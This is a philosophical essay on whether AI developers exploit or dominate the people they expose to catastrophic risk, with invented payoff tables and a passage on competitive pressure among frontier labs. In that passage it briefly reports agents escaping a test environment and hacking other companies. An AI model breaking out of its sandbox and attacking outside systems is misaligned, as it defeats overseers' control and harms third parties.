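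Estimates for AI are also uncertain, but many are high. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk, and above 10% for five of them, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. According to the study, many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. The study also acknowledges that bias may have inflated the answers, which matched those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. But even if the estimates were ten times too high, a 5% risk would still be 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

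Finally, the system must be equitable. As with AI, the public bears most of the danger from aircraft and medicines, but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing harm. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the mechanisms that hold those industries to account are only beginning to exist for AI, or don't exist. People harmed by AI therefore have little recourse, and developers face little pressure to prevent that harm.

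The benefits may also be unfairly distributed. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes the bioethicist Alta Charo, who expected the benefits of the virus experiments to go mainly to richer people and countries because they have better healthcare. Medical advances from AI could easily follow the same pattern. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* describes a set of questions from Hermansson and Hansson, including whether a new risk will fall on people who already face others. An engineered pandemic would probably do the most harm where hospitals are already poor.

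Everyday risks from AI, such as bad advice from a chatbot, could satisfy the rule if almost everyone gained from the technology and injured people could get compensation. Developers haven't shown that catastrophic risk satisfies it. They can't show that each exposed person gains, and the institutions that would make the system equitable mostly don't exist.

A critic might object that this standard would have stopped aviation too, since safety rules and fair compensation usually come after an invention. The objection is reasonable when accidents are small enough for society to learn from them, but much weaker if the first serious accident could be a global catastrophe.

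### One dose and ten people

Berkey argues that exploitation can wrong people who weren't part of the deal. In the simplest case, someone has a dose of a drug that cost $10, and one person will die without it. The owner sells it to that person for 90% of their income for the rest of their life. The owner had a duty to supply the drug at a reasonable price, so the nonworseness claim is no defence.

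Now suppose ten people need the single dose. All ten beg to buy it on the same terms, the owner picks one, and the other nine die. If exploitation can wrong only the parties to a deal, the owner has wronged only the person who survived. Berkey finds this implausible, because the nine had just as good a claim to the drug as the buyer and ended up much worse off.

There was only one dose, so the nine who didn't get it can't complain for that reason alone. According to Berkey, the owner owed it to each of the ten to sell the dose to one of them at a reasonable price, and wronged all ten by failing to do so.

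One objection is that the owner wronged the nine by making the offer but exploited only the buyer. Berkey replies that the owner would then have two rather odd duties, one to all ten to make sure somebody gets the dose and another to the buyer alone to charge a fair price. It is more natural to say that the owner owed all ten a fair sale from the start. By insisting on an extortionate price, the owner also showed too little concern for all of them.

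Before the owner chose, any of the ten might have been the buyer, so they all had an interest in the price. Even those who were not chosen can therefore complain about it, strange as that may seem.

Berkey applies the argument to a sweatshop that receives 10,000 applications for 500 jobs. The availability of the 9,500 people it turns away helps keep wages low. Berkey concludes that the firm wrongs and exploits them as well, along with people in other cities who would have applied if it had opened there. On this view, once the firm decides to hire some of these people, it owes it to all of them to offer decent terms to whoever gets the jobs, even if it had no duty to hire anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which competition from the unemployed lowers wages, but holds that the employer exploits only the workers it employs.

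The disagreement affects who should receive compensation. Suppose the firm has to give up $250,000 that it gained by underpaying its 500 workers. Each worker would get $500 if the money went only to them, but $25 if it were split equally among all 10,000 applicants, and the people who did the work might reasonably object to the equal split.

The argument clearly applies to some people exposed to AI risk. If several towns wanted to host a data centre and their competing bids drove down the payment, the losing towns are like the rejected applicants. People who need an AI-designed drug but lose it to someone who pays an extortionate price are like the nine patients.

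Berkey's argument is harder to apply to the fisherman. Berkey's outsiders would have taken the exploitative deal if they could, but the fisherman may want nothing to do with AI. The drug's owner left the nine patients in a danger they already faced, whereas a developer creates a new one. Berkey's complaint about too little concern applies to a developer that skips affordable safety work, but the fisherman could make that complaint even if the developer earned nothing. The ten-person case therefore shows that people can complain of exploitation without having made a deal, but it doesn't establish that developers exploit everyone they put at risk.

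### Two wrongs

The neighbour who picked the apples did wrong by not asking and by keeping too much of the money. A developer can likewise wrong people by imposing an unjustified risk on them and by profiting unfairly from it, and either wrong can occur without the other. Power over people may be a further wrong.

| | The exposed get a fair share | The developer keeps too much |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is justified | Neither wrong | Unfair profit |
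| The risk is unjustified | Unjustified risk | Both wrongs |

A charity that released a dangerous AI system for free could wrong people by putting them at risk, even if it did not exploit them. Conversely, a developer could take every reasonable precaution and win public approval for its project, then use its control of the technology to keep almost all the gain.

Each wrong calls for a different remedy. Berkey holds that someone who made $1,000 from a deal, but would have made at most $500 on fair terms, must give up at least the extra $500. In the invented AI project, the developer could split the gains equally by transferring 15 units to the people exposed to the risk. Their net gain would then be 35, but their expected loss would still be 10. If the developer instead spent the 15 units on safety and reduced that loss to 2, their net gain would be 28. Some of them might prefer the money,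 and they might be right, but the developer shouldn't make that choice for them.

Hansson's rule links the two wrongs by making a fair share of the advantages one of the conditions for imposing a risk. A developer could therefore make an otherwise acceptable risk unacceptable by keeping too much of the gains, and sharing them would correct that. This might suggest that a large enough payment can justify any risk.

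But payment makes up for imposing the risk only if the unfair division of the gains was the only thing wrong with it. Payment can't compensate people who have died, and it doesn't excuse a danger that the developer could easily have avoided. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports an argument by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and colleagues, based on rules for medical experiments, that risky research is unjustified if a safer method would bring the same benefits. By that standard, a developer that gave away all its profits but left out a cheap safeguard would still wrong the people it put at risk.

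## Power, disrespect and domination

A developer could take every reasonable precaution, give half the surplus to the people exposed to the risk, and still decide on its own how much danger they will face next year. Some philosophers think exploitation is mainly the use of this kind of power, or the disrespect shown by profiting from it. If they are right, dividing the surplus fairly may not remove the main wrong.

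### Profiting from weakness

The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that we have a special duty to protect people who are particularly vulnerable to our choices. Exploiters break this duty by pressing their advantage against the people they ought to protect. The duty comes from the other person's dependence and doesn't require an agreement, so it easily covers the fisherman with no internet connection, who has never dealt with a developer but could die from a developer's carelessness.

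The philosopher Allen Wood thinks exploitation degrades people. Vrousalis explains in a review of the field that this view relies on Kant's idea that people have a worth beyond any price, so treating someone's weakness as a chance to make money is demeaning. Wood applies this to capitalist employers, who have to make a profit to survive and therefore treat workers as they treat machines. Ruth Sample similarly thinks that exploiters use other people merely as means to their own ends. Critics object that this description also fits theft, which isn't exploitation.

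Richard Arneson, a philosopher who thinks exploitation is a matter of unfair terms, objects that these views condemn too much. A rich surgeon profits from the bad state of a patient's liver, and a gardener from the bad state of someone's patio, but that alone doesn't make either of them an exploiter. Nor does a shop exploit a hungry customer by selling them a sandwich at the ordinary price, and refusing to serve hungry people would not show them more respect. On his view, if the shop charged $200 to someone about to faint, the sale would be exploitative because of the price.

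Goodin's duty withstands this objection better than Wood's view does, because selling food at an ordinary price is a good way to look after hungry people. But it then leads to the same conclusion about the sandwich as Arneson's. It adds something only where fair terms and protection require different things, as when a developer pays people well for a danger it could have cheaply removed.

### Domination for profit

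Vrousalis tries to keep power at the centre of exploitation without condemning the surgeon. The view has become prominent over the past fifteen years, although French (2026), in *Is Capitalist Exploitation a Kind of Domination?*, finds it less convincing than it first appears. It can be set out in three steps:

1. A has power over B, for example because A owns the only well and B needs water.
2. A gets B to act for reasons that depend on that power. This is domination.
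3. A gains from it. Exploitation is "the dividend A extracts from B's servitude".

Good surgeons, teachers and parents have power over others but help them act for reasons unrelated to that power, such as a patient's own health. According to Vrousalis, bosses are like pimps and bullies in that they get people to act for reasons that depend on their power over them.

The sandwich buyer pays to eat and can usually go to the shop next door. Suppose the shop is the only one for miles, and the owner makes customers sweep the floor and laugh at bad jokes before serving them. They would comply because the owner controls the food, and a domination theorist can say the owner is treating them as servants.

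It is harder to say where ordinary trade ends and servitude begins. Even someone buying a sandwich pays partly because the shop would otherwise keep it. A domination theorist could reply that this matters only when the customer has no decent alternative. But a patient who can reach only one surgeon has no decent alternative, and pays because the surgeon could refuse to operate. If the fee is modest, most of us would still not call the patient a servant.

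In Vrousalis's main argument, someone is trapped in a pit, and a passer-by who could easily help will do so only if the person pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis argues that we can tell this is exploitation without knowing how wealth is distributed or who is to blame for the fall. He concludes that exploitation can be fair, since some inequalities are fair and people can exploit any inequality.

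A version of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper illustrates the same point with numbers. Ant works all summer while Grasshopper does nothing, and in winter Ant offers to sell Grasshopper food at a very high price.

| | Ant's welfare | Grasshopper's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 3 | 2 |
| Food at a very high price | 12 | 3 |

By stipulation, Ant deserves so much more than Grasshopper that even 12 is too little for Ant. The deal therefore brings the distribution closer to what each deserves. Yet Ant could have helped Grasshopper without losing anything, and chose instead to prey on Grasshopper's misery. Vrousalis thinks this is as exploitative as the offer at the pit.

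Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, suspects that people condemn the offer at the pit because a million euros is an unfair price. If the passer-by asks a fair price instead, it is hard to see any exploitation, although the person in the pit is just as helpless. If that person had climbed a fence and ignored a sign stating the price of rescue, Ferguson says we could either deny that their recklessness makes every price fair, or accept that the price is fair and conclude that there is no exploitation. The first option seems better, because Grasshopper can be to blame for having no food and still have a complaint about what Ant charges for it.

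Vrousalis has a further reply, because a fair price can leave someone who can't afford it at another person's mercy. Suppose €50 is fair for the rescue, but the person in the pit has no money and must work off the debt by doing whatever the rescuer says. Even if the price is fair, the power to give any order could be a serious wrong. Someone on Ferguson's side could answer that unlimited obedience was never a fair way to pay €50. That answer is plausible, but it means we have to consider power when we judge whether terms are fair.

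### Knowing that the gain is wrong

Ferguson also thinks unfairness isn't enough for exploitation. A return bus ticket costs $5 every day, but the trip is worth more to Ferguson when it rains or when there is a class to teach. If a fair price has to divide the surplus in a particular way, the fare is unfair on most days, sometimes to the passenger and sometimes to the bus company. Nobody knows which, so it would be odd to blame either.

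Ferguson therefore looks for a second condition about the exploiter's state of mind, and rejects several candidates. Requiring an intention to gain unfairly is too strict, because a company that opened a shop in a region for strategic reasons, merely foreseeing that it would pay unfair wages there, would still be to blame. Requiring knowledge that the terms are unfair is also too strict. Suppose a seller who believes that odd-numbered prices are unfair on Tuesdays sells an apple for $151 on a Tuesday. The seller is right that the price is unfair, but only by luck, and so doesn't know it. Exploiters don't have to believe that the terms are unfair either, because a follower of Vrousalis might think a deal wrong only because it dominates the other side.

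On the resulting two-factor account, A exploits B when A gains unfairly from B and either believes that this gain wrongs B or is culpably unaware that it does. The condition about culpable unawareness covers most slaveholders who thought slavery was acceptable, because they should have known better. Ferguson accepts that a slaveholder who had honestly investigated and found only propaganda might not be an exploiter, but slavery would still wrong the slave in other ways.

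Developers could rarely claim that they had never considered how the gains are divided, since some of them have announced plans for sharing those gains. They might sincerely think their share is fair, but whether that excuses them depends on how seriously they have examined the question. A company that avoided the question to keep a clear conscience would be culpable.

Suppose two developers each leave the people exposed to risk 15 units short of a fair share. One has made an honest mistake after careful study, and the other knows the share is unfair. On Ferguson's account, only the developer that knows exploits anyone, but the exposed people are 15 units short in both cases. The second factor is therefore more useful for deciding whom to blame than for deciding what people should receive.

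### What people call exploitation

These theories disagree partly about how to use the word "exploitation", and Ferguson and colleagues tested how people use it. They surveyed about 550 philosophers and 1,500 members of the public and found, as mentioned earlier, that unequal gains and unequal power reinforce each other. The study plan, *How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson 2022), describes 31 short scenarios about making, buying and selling mugs. Some involve unequal gains or the use of power, and others add bad luck, unmet basic needs, disrespect, or power that came from an injustice.

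Everyone began with the same two control scenarios and then saw a random selection of the rest. The researchers recruited members of the public in Britain and the United States through an online platform, and each rated 10 scenarios. The philosophers could choose to rate another 10. The scale ran from 0 ("not at all exploitative") to 100 ("maximally exploitative"), and the survey produced over 23,000 ratings.

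When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority answered "not at all exploitative". People saw exploitation as especially severe when one side's power came from an injustice, while disrespectful attitudes and bad luck had much weaker effects. Philosophers and the public largely agreed, though philosophers gave slightly more weight to power and the public gave more to disrespect and unequal outcomes.

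The political left and right both understood exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes, according to Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026), in which the researchers discuss their results. The article, in a socialist magazine, goes too far in calling this a vindication of the left's structural critique of economic relations. A libertarian and a Marxist can agree that a monopolist who overcharges customers is exploiting them, and still disagree about whether an ordinary employer has that sort of power.

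Surveys like this are useful because philosophers often appeal to what "most people would say". Allard and Cova defend such experiments as part of political philosophy in *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*. This survey's results count against the idea that people apply the word "exploitation" only to unfair divisions, or only to domination. They fit better with mixed theories such as the one in *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, which defines exploitation as using power over others in a way that goes against solidarity with them. The weak effect of disrespect is less of a problem for Wood and Sample than it looks, because people can be polite to someone they are using merely as a means.

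But the survey can't establish which theory is morally correct. Many societies once accepted slavery, and that didn't make it right. A high rating shows that people think the word fits, but it doesn't show how wrong the act is or whether anyone should forbid it. People who buy mugs have also agreed to a deal and face no catastrophe, so extending the results to AI takes some guesswork.

### Who decides about AI risk

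Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, ask who decides on a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. A solo climber has all three roles. A passenger in a self-driving taxi benefits and bears risk, but depends on the developer's decisions. A pedestrian may bear the risk without benefiting. Users of frontier AI differ from the fisherman in the same way.

Douglas and colleagues then use the idea of *dominating risk impositions*, from the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm. In these relationships, the people exposed to a risk depend on whoever decides about it, have less power than the decision-maker, and can't limit or control the decision. The last condition isn't met if the decision-maker is constrained by effective rules that everyone concerned knows about, or if the people exposed have asked someone to decide for them and can hold that person to account.

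This sense of domination comes from republican political theory, in which freedom means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. Unlike Vrousalis's, it doesn't require the powerful side to get anyone to do anything. A slave whose master is kind and never gives orders is still dominated, since the master could start giving them at any time.

The fisherman depends on developers for part of his safety. They decide when to train a more capable system, how long to test it and how much to spend on precautions, and he has no comparable power over them. Developers do have to obey the law, and courts can make them pay damages. But a rule counts as a check only if it is effective and everyone concerned can know about it, so a private understanding between a company and a government doesn't qualify. A rule that Americans can enforce may also do little for the fisherman, who can't vote in the United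 States.

Internal safeguards have a similar weakness. A company that promises to pause if its tests reveal a danger has limited itself, but if it can rewrite the promise whenever it likes, the people exposed to the risk still depend on its goodwill. Even a company that always kept such promises would be in the position of the kind master.

On Vrousalis's definition, the fisherman probably isn't dominated. He fishes for the same reasons as before, and no developer has made him do anything. The definition applies more clearly to a small business that has built its product on one company's model and accepts harsh new terms because that company could cut it off. It would also apply to an official who weakens a safety rule because a developer threatens to build its data centre elsewhere.

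Some people fall between these cases because they have to adjust to developers' choices but don't take orders from them. An illustrator may retrain because image generators have made the old job hopeless, and a hospital may buy new defences because AI has made cyberattacks easier. Having to plan one's life around decisions one can't influence is a large part of what republicans object to. Vrousalis could reply that these people are responding to a change in their circumstances, as they would to a flood. But if someone caused the flood by opening a dam, people could argue with that person, as they can with developers.

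The republican definition may cover too much. A large bank or a neighbouring country can also expose people to risks they can't control, and it isn't feasible to give everyone a say in everything that might affect them. The complaint of domination is strongest when the possible harm is severe, a few people make the decision, and they have chosen not to adopt a workable check on their power.

### An equal split under the developer's control

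Suppose the developer in the invented AI project transfers 15 units to the exposed, so that each side gains 35. Assume this division is fair and every exposed person gains. The developer alone still chooses the level of risk, and it can stop the payments whenever it likes.

| Account | Verdict on the 35–35 split |
|---|---|
| Exploitation is unfair terms | No exploitation |
| Two-factor account | No exploitation, because the developer's gain is fair |
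| Duty to protect the vulnerable | Wrong if the developer profits by leaving out precautions it owes them |
| Respect for persons | Wrong if the developer treats their safety merely as a cost of doing business |
| Domination for profit | Exploitation of those whom the developer gets to serve its interests through its power over them |
| Dominating risk imposition | Wrong to all who depend on the developer's unchecked decisions, though not necessarily exploitation |

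Monopoly power raised exploitation ratings in the mug survey. If that result carries over, many people would also rate this arrangement as somewhat exploitative, though probably much less so than the original division of 50 and 20.

On Vrousalis's account, payments meant to cure unfairness could even make matters worse, by giving the developer a new way to dominate people. Suppose a town has always criticised the developer's safety record. Once the town depends on its part of the 15 units to run a school, the developer lets the town know that it prefers to support friendly communities, and the town stops complaining. The town is better off than before and its share is fair, but it keeps quiet because the developer could take the money away, and the developer profits from its silence.

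A binding contract would prevent this abuse, because the developer couldn't use the money as a threat. But it wouldn't give people exposed to the risk a say over it. For that, they would need something like an independent regulator that could stop the project and that also had a duty to hear their objections and explain its decisions.

Suppose the regulator costs 4 units and changes nothing else. The surplus falls from 70 to 66, so an equal split gives each side 33 instead of 35. If only the division mattered, the exposed would have lost 2 units for nothing. Republicans would say they had gained something valuable in return, because their safety no longer depended on the developer's goodwill. Some of the exposed might still prefer the money, which is hard to call irrational if they trust the developer. But the regulator also protects those who don't trust the developer, and they have no other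 way to stop depending on its goodwill.

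## Exploitation built into ownership and competition

Developers can make decisions about other people's safety partly because they own the models and the chips. They are also competing with each other, which affects how they use that power. Some theorists therefore look beyond how one company treats the people it affects, and ask whether property is unfairly distributed or whether competition rewards companies for taking unfair advantage. Philosophers call exploitation that arises in these ways structural exploitation.

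### Leaving with a share of the assets

Karl Marx measured exploitation in hours of work. In his theory, as the economist John Roemer summarizes it in *Property relations vs. surplus value in Marxian exploitation* (2009), employers exploit people who work longer than it takes to produce the goods their wages buy. In a 12-hour day, someone might spend 7 hours earning their own wages and 5 working for the employer's benefit. This definition depends on a theory of value that most economists have given up. Roemer also thought it focused too narrowly on the workplace, since employers can profit this way only because they own the factories and the workers don't.

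In 1982, Roemer proposed a test based on ownership. Imagine that a group leaves society and takes a specified share of the assets with it. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rest of society exploits the group if:

1. the group would be better off after leaving
2. the rest would then be worse off
3. the rest dominate the group.

Roemer later added that everyone else must also be worse off if the exploited group leaves with only what it already owns. This condition separates exploitation from inequality alone. Suppose a rich island and a poor island never trade. With an equal share of their combined wealth, the poor islanders would be better off and the rich ones worse off. But the rich islanders would lose nothing if the poor left with only what they already own, so by this test the rich don't exploit them.

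Feudal, capitalist and socialist exploitation differ only in what the group takes with it.

| Type of exploitation | What the group takes | Who might pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal | What it already has | Serfs who owe a lord work or rent |
| Capitalist | An equal share per person of assets that can change hands, such as land and machines | Workers who own no machines |
| Socialist | An equal share of those assets and of skills and talents | People whose skills earn little |

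A serf grows 10 sacks of grain and gives 4 to a lord for worthless protection. If the serf could leave this arrangement and keep the same plot, they would have 10 sacks instead of 6, so this is feudal exploitation. A factory worker who left with only their labour would probably be worse off, so the worker's case isn't feudal exploitation. It could still be capitalist exploitation, if the worker would do better by leaving with an equal share of the machines.

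The test doesn't determine which assets people ought to have. Two people could accept all of Roemer's conditions and still disagree about capitalism, because only one of them thinks everyone has a claim to an equal share of the machines.

### The puritans and the lazy

Roemer's theory is about property, but he needed to include domination because of cases like one that the philosopher Jon Elster described in *Roemer versus Roemer* (1982). Two groups, the puritans and the lazy, are equal in size and assets and never trade. The puritans work long hours, but their religion motivates them only while they can see the lazy group, whom they smugly believe to be damned. The lazy group finds the puritans' way of life repulsive, wrongly blames hard work for it, and so works very little.

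If the lazy group left with its share of the assets, the puritans would no longer put it off working, and it would be better off. The puritans would lose their motivation and be worse off. They would also be worse off if they were the ones to leave, so Roemer's added condition doesn't rule out this case. Without the domination condition, the puritans would count as exploiting the lazy group just by looking at its members, even if the two groups had never dealt with each other.

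The philosopher Will Kymlicka called the dominance condition ad hoc, because Roemer's objection to capitalism was about who owns what. Roemer admitted that the idea of dominance was too unclear to make his definition a satisfactory analysis. Mixed theories may do better by accepting that exploitation involves both an unfair distribution and something like domination.

### What could the exposed take with them?

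In the invented AI project, the exposed people gain 20 units and the developer gains 50. Suppose the exposed people stop dealing with the developer and build their own AI. The table uses invented figures to show what they might gain, depending on what they take with them and whether leaving frees them from the risk the developer imposes, a loss to them of 10 units.

| What the exposed take | Net gain if leaving ends the risk | Net gain if the risk remains |
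|---|---|---|
| Their own labour | 0 | −10 |
| Also a share of public research and training data | 24 | 14 |
| Also a share of the computing capital | 50 | 40 |

If the exposed had only their labour, they would do worse than the 20 units they have now, so by this test nobody is exploiting them. With research and data, they could build modest systems, but computing power is expensive. Furendal cites estimates that Google spent around $900 training its first Transformer model in 2017 and around $190 million training Gemini Ultra in 2023.

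A global risk would remain after people left, so they would gain only 14 by leaving with a share of research and data. That is less than 20, so the verdict stays the same. It changes only when they also take computing capital. If leaving ended the risk, the share of research and data would be enough to change the verdict, because they would gain 24.

This result is perverse because the harder it is to escape a developer's risk, the less people gain by leaving, and the less likely the developer is to count as an exploiter. The obvious fix is to count safety among the assets the group takes when it leaves, because the group was always entitled to it. Roemer's test allows this, since the assets can be whatever a theory of justice says people should have. But then we need to know whether people have a right not to face the risk, which the test can't establish.

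The claim to data is also easier to defend than the claim to chips. Taxpayers funded much of the research, and a developer that shares a copy of its data still has the original. It would be worse off only from losing its customers and workers. But the developer would lose every chip the exposed took, and its investors paid for those chips. The exposed are nearly everyone, so an equal share per person would give them nearly all the chips. People who think the investors came by their money fairly will probably accept a share of the data at most.

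Customers and workers easily satisfy the condition Roemer added later, because a developer that cut itself off from them would have no income. The fisherman with no internet connection doesn't satisfy it, because the developer would lose nothing if it left with everything it owns and never affected him again. By Roemer's test, the developer isn't exploiting him, even if he is poor and in danger.

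### Does there have to be an earlier injustice?

The philosopher Hillel Steiner traces exploitation to a particular injustice rather than an unfair distribution of property. On his account, A exploits B if an earlier injustice causes A to gain more from their dealings, and B to gain less, than they otherwise would. Suppose someone works for $2 an hour because they were unjustly shut out of jobs that paid $5. Steiner would say their employer exploits them, even if somebody else shut them out. But if they earn $2 because few people want their skills, the employer doesn't exploit them, even if they are very poor and the employer could afford to pay much more.

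Zwolinski (2011), in *Structural Exploitation*, argues that background injustice should play "fairly little" part in deciding whether a sweatshop exploits its workers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of his counterexamples. In the first, a rescuer demands everything owned by a traveller who is stranded in the desert through their own bad planning. The rescuer exploits the traveller even though there was no earlier injustice. In the second, a builder charges a homeowner the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone.

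Steiner's defenders have a good answer about the builder, which is that the arson brought the builder an extra job but not a higher price. If arsonists had burned down a whole street and the builders had doubled their prices, it would be much less clear that the builders had done nothing wrong.

The traveller's case is harder to explain. One could argue that it is unjust to threaten to leave someone to die, however they came to be in danger. Another reply, again based on moral hazard, is that careless people have to accept worse terms. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti's work suggests a compromise, because she separates what people are responsible for from how much they should lose as a result. The traveller might reasonably pay more than someone who had been robbed of their water, but not everything they own. This seems right, but it means the price can be unfair even if nobody had treated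 the traveller unjustly before.

A developer therefore can't disprove exploitation by showing that it acquired all its property fairly. Selling medical AI in a country where an unjust war has destroyed the hospitals isn't exploitative in itself either, because exploitation depends on the terms of the deal.

### When unfairness pays

Other accounts of structural exploitation concern the choices that a system leaves people. For the political theorist Maeve McKeown, exploitation is structural when social systems limit the options of disadvantaged groups in ways that benefit more powerful groups. Gabriel Wollner focuses on the exploiter's options, and considers a structure exploitative if someone in a certain position has to take unfair advantage of others to earn as much as possible.

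In *Anonymous exploitation*, Wollner (2019) also argues that exploiters need not be individuals, or even organised groups that can make decisions. AI developers as a whole are a good example of an unorganised group, since they have no common board or chief executive.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to take precautions that they owe to the exposed. The table shows one developer's profit, in invented units.

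| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 30 | 5 |
| Developer skips them | 40 | 15 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns 10 more by skipping the precautions. The rival is in the same position, so both skip them and earn 15 each. They would have earned 30 each if both had taken them, perhaps because accidents make the public distrust the whole industry. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it meets Wollner's condition because each developer maximises its profit by leaving the people exposed to the risk in danger.

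It sounds odd to say that a structure exploits anyone, since a market doesn't gain anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is more plausible that structures create the conditions in which some people can exploit others. But Wollner's idea still helps to find a remedy, which is one of its purposes according to *Exploitation and the social economy* (Ferguson and Vrousalis 2019). Replacing a greedy executive with a kinder one wouldn't change any number in the table, but a penalty of 12 units for skipping precautions would reduce the 40 to 28 and the 15 to 3, so taking precautions would always yield more.

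Competition has the opposite effect in Wertheimer's theory, where a second tow-truck driver saves the stranded motorist from an extortionate price. This works because the motorist is a customer and can choose the cheaper driver. Rival developers may likewise give users better terms, but no developer will win the fisherman's business by being more careful, because he doesn't buy anything.

In *The market, competition, and structural exploitation*, Kuch counts leaving outsiders to bear the costs as one of the main forms of exploitation in markets. Kuch thinks competition encourages exploitation even among people who start with decent motives. A company that saves money by exploiting people puts its rivals at a disadvantage, which pressures them to do the same, whereas a doctor who takes bribes puts no such pressure on other doctors.

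Suspicion can have the same effect. In one of Kuch's examples, a meat supplier sees a competitor selling at a remarkably low price. The competitor may just be more efficient, but the supplier assumes it is using rotten meat and starts doing the same. A developer that can't see how thoroughly its rivals test their models might make the same mistake.

### What AI companies' employees say

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that AI could soon speed up its own development beyond human control. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling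 the pace of AI development.

Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing AI as it became more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

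We would expect people in a prisoner's dilemma to say this, because they would prefer everyone to be more careful but don't want to go first. But it doesn't prove structural exploitation, because moving fast takes unfair advantage of people exposed to the risk only if developers owe them more caution. Some of the pressure also comes from fear of falling behind China, not from the pursuit of revenue. And employees have an interest in blaming competition for what their companies do, although these employees also admitted that their own work could become uncontrollable, which companies usually prefer not to publicize.

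The signatories also differ over whether companies are unable to stop or unwilling to. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Companies have taken some steps alone. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had to pause its own training after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whether or not other companies did the same. If rivals also let such evaluators in, this could reduce the kind of suspicion that made Kuch's supplier use rotten meat. Amodei thinks limiting the rate of progress requires coordination between companies, and eventually between countries, and that some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support.

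### Does competition excuse a single developer?

Whether competition excuses a developer for omitting a precaution depends partly on what the precaution would cost. Competition is no excuse for omitting a cheap safeguard that wouldn't affect the developer's position. Even in the table, a careful developer whose rival is careless gives up 10 units of profit, which is a real sacrifice, but still earns 5 and stays in business.

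If being careful turned a profit of 5 units into a loss of 10, the developer would eventually have to close. Kuch doesn't think this automatically excuses exploitation, and suggests it may be reasonable to expect a supplier to accept large losses or even go out of business. That is a lot to ask of a shopkeeper whose family depends on the shop, but less to ask of a frontier developer's investors, most of whom could put their money elsewhere.

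A developer might answer that closing would achieve nothing because rivals would take its place. Kuch accepts that once nearly every company in a market exploits people, one company's departure makes almost no difference. But there are only a few frontier developers, so each has more influence than one meat supplier among thousands. If a careful developer left, people exposed to AI risk might even be in more danger. That could justify staying, but only if the developer is more careful than the companies that would replace it.

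Developers also create the competitive pressure they complain about. One that releases a model early to beat a rival gives that rival a reason to hurry, so it can't treat the rival's haste as something it had no part in. Competitive pressure is a much more convincing excuse from a developer that tries to change the situation than from one that says only common rules would let it slow down while lobbying against them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement but added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government gets involved.

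## Future generations and whole populations

People who will be born in 2150 may have to live with the results of an AI developer's decisions, but they can't offer the developer anything, refuse its terms or retaliate later. They lack the options that people have today, such as customers leaving a developer, employees signing a public statement, or rivals agreeing to slow down together. A whole population also has trouble bargaining, because it can speak only through a government, which may not represent everyone.

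### What the living can gain from people not yet born

An exploiter must gain from the person exploited, and it is hard to see what anyone could gain from people who don't yet exist. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) describes the difficulty for theories that base justice on bargaining: the living gain nothing by saving for later generations, and later generations can't threaten them. Vrousalis concludes that we can't exploit people whose lives don't overlap with ours, writing that "labour and effortful contribution do not flow backwards in time" (quoted in Brouwer 2025, *Exploiting Posterity*).

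The philosopher Christopher Bertram took a different view in *Exploitation and intergenerational justice* (2007). Brouwer summarises Bertram's view as being that exploitation occurs when people cooperate but their rewards are out of proportion to their efforts. Cooperation can last longer than any one life. Liverpool Football Club, for example, dates from the 1890s, and each generation of supporters has had to keep it going. If one generation enjoyed the matches but let the stadium fall down, it would exploit the next, just as a lazy worker exploits colleagues.

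Mulkeen (2023), in *Intergenerational Exploitation*, objects that gifts are also out of proportion to anything the recipient does, yet nobody thinks they are exploitative. Mulkeen also thinks exploitation needs some kind of exchange. A diner who slips out of a restaurant and leaves strangers to pay the bill seems to have robbed them rather than exploited them. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, adds that we don't generally cooperate with our distant descendants. A developer in 2026 and a farmer in 2150 don't share an enterprise the way supporters of the same club do.

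It matters whether the living need later people to gain. Suppose a town fells its forest and sells the timber for $10 million. Later residents lose the forest, but the town would have earned just as much if nobody had come after it. If the town instead borrows $10 million on long terms, it needs later residents, because no bank would lend the money unless someone would be there to repay it. Mulkeen applies a distinction from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A drunk driver who hits someone would rather the road had been empty, whereas someone who kills a person for their organs needs the victim.

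Rendall therefore treats debt as an important exception. Rendall thinks that when we use up resources, we take part of our distant descendants' inheritance, and so exploit our position at their expense more than we exploit them.

Borrowing can be fair. James Madison thought a debt was acceptable if it didn't exceed the benefits that the borrowers passed on, and Mulkeen uses a similar test. The table applies it to the town's loan, with invented figures and no interest.

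| How the town spends the loan | Value to later residents | They repay | Their net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a party | $0 | $10 million | −$10 million |
| Half on a party, half on a small bridge | $12 million | $10 million | +$2 million |
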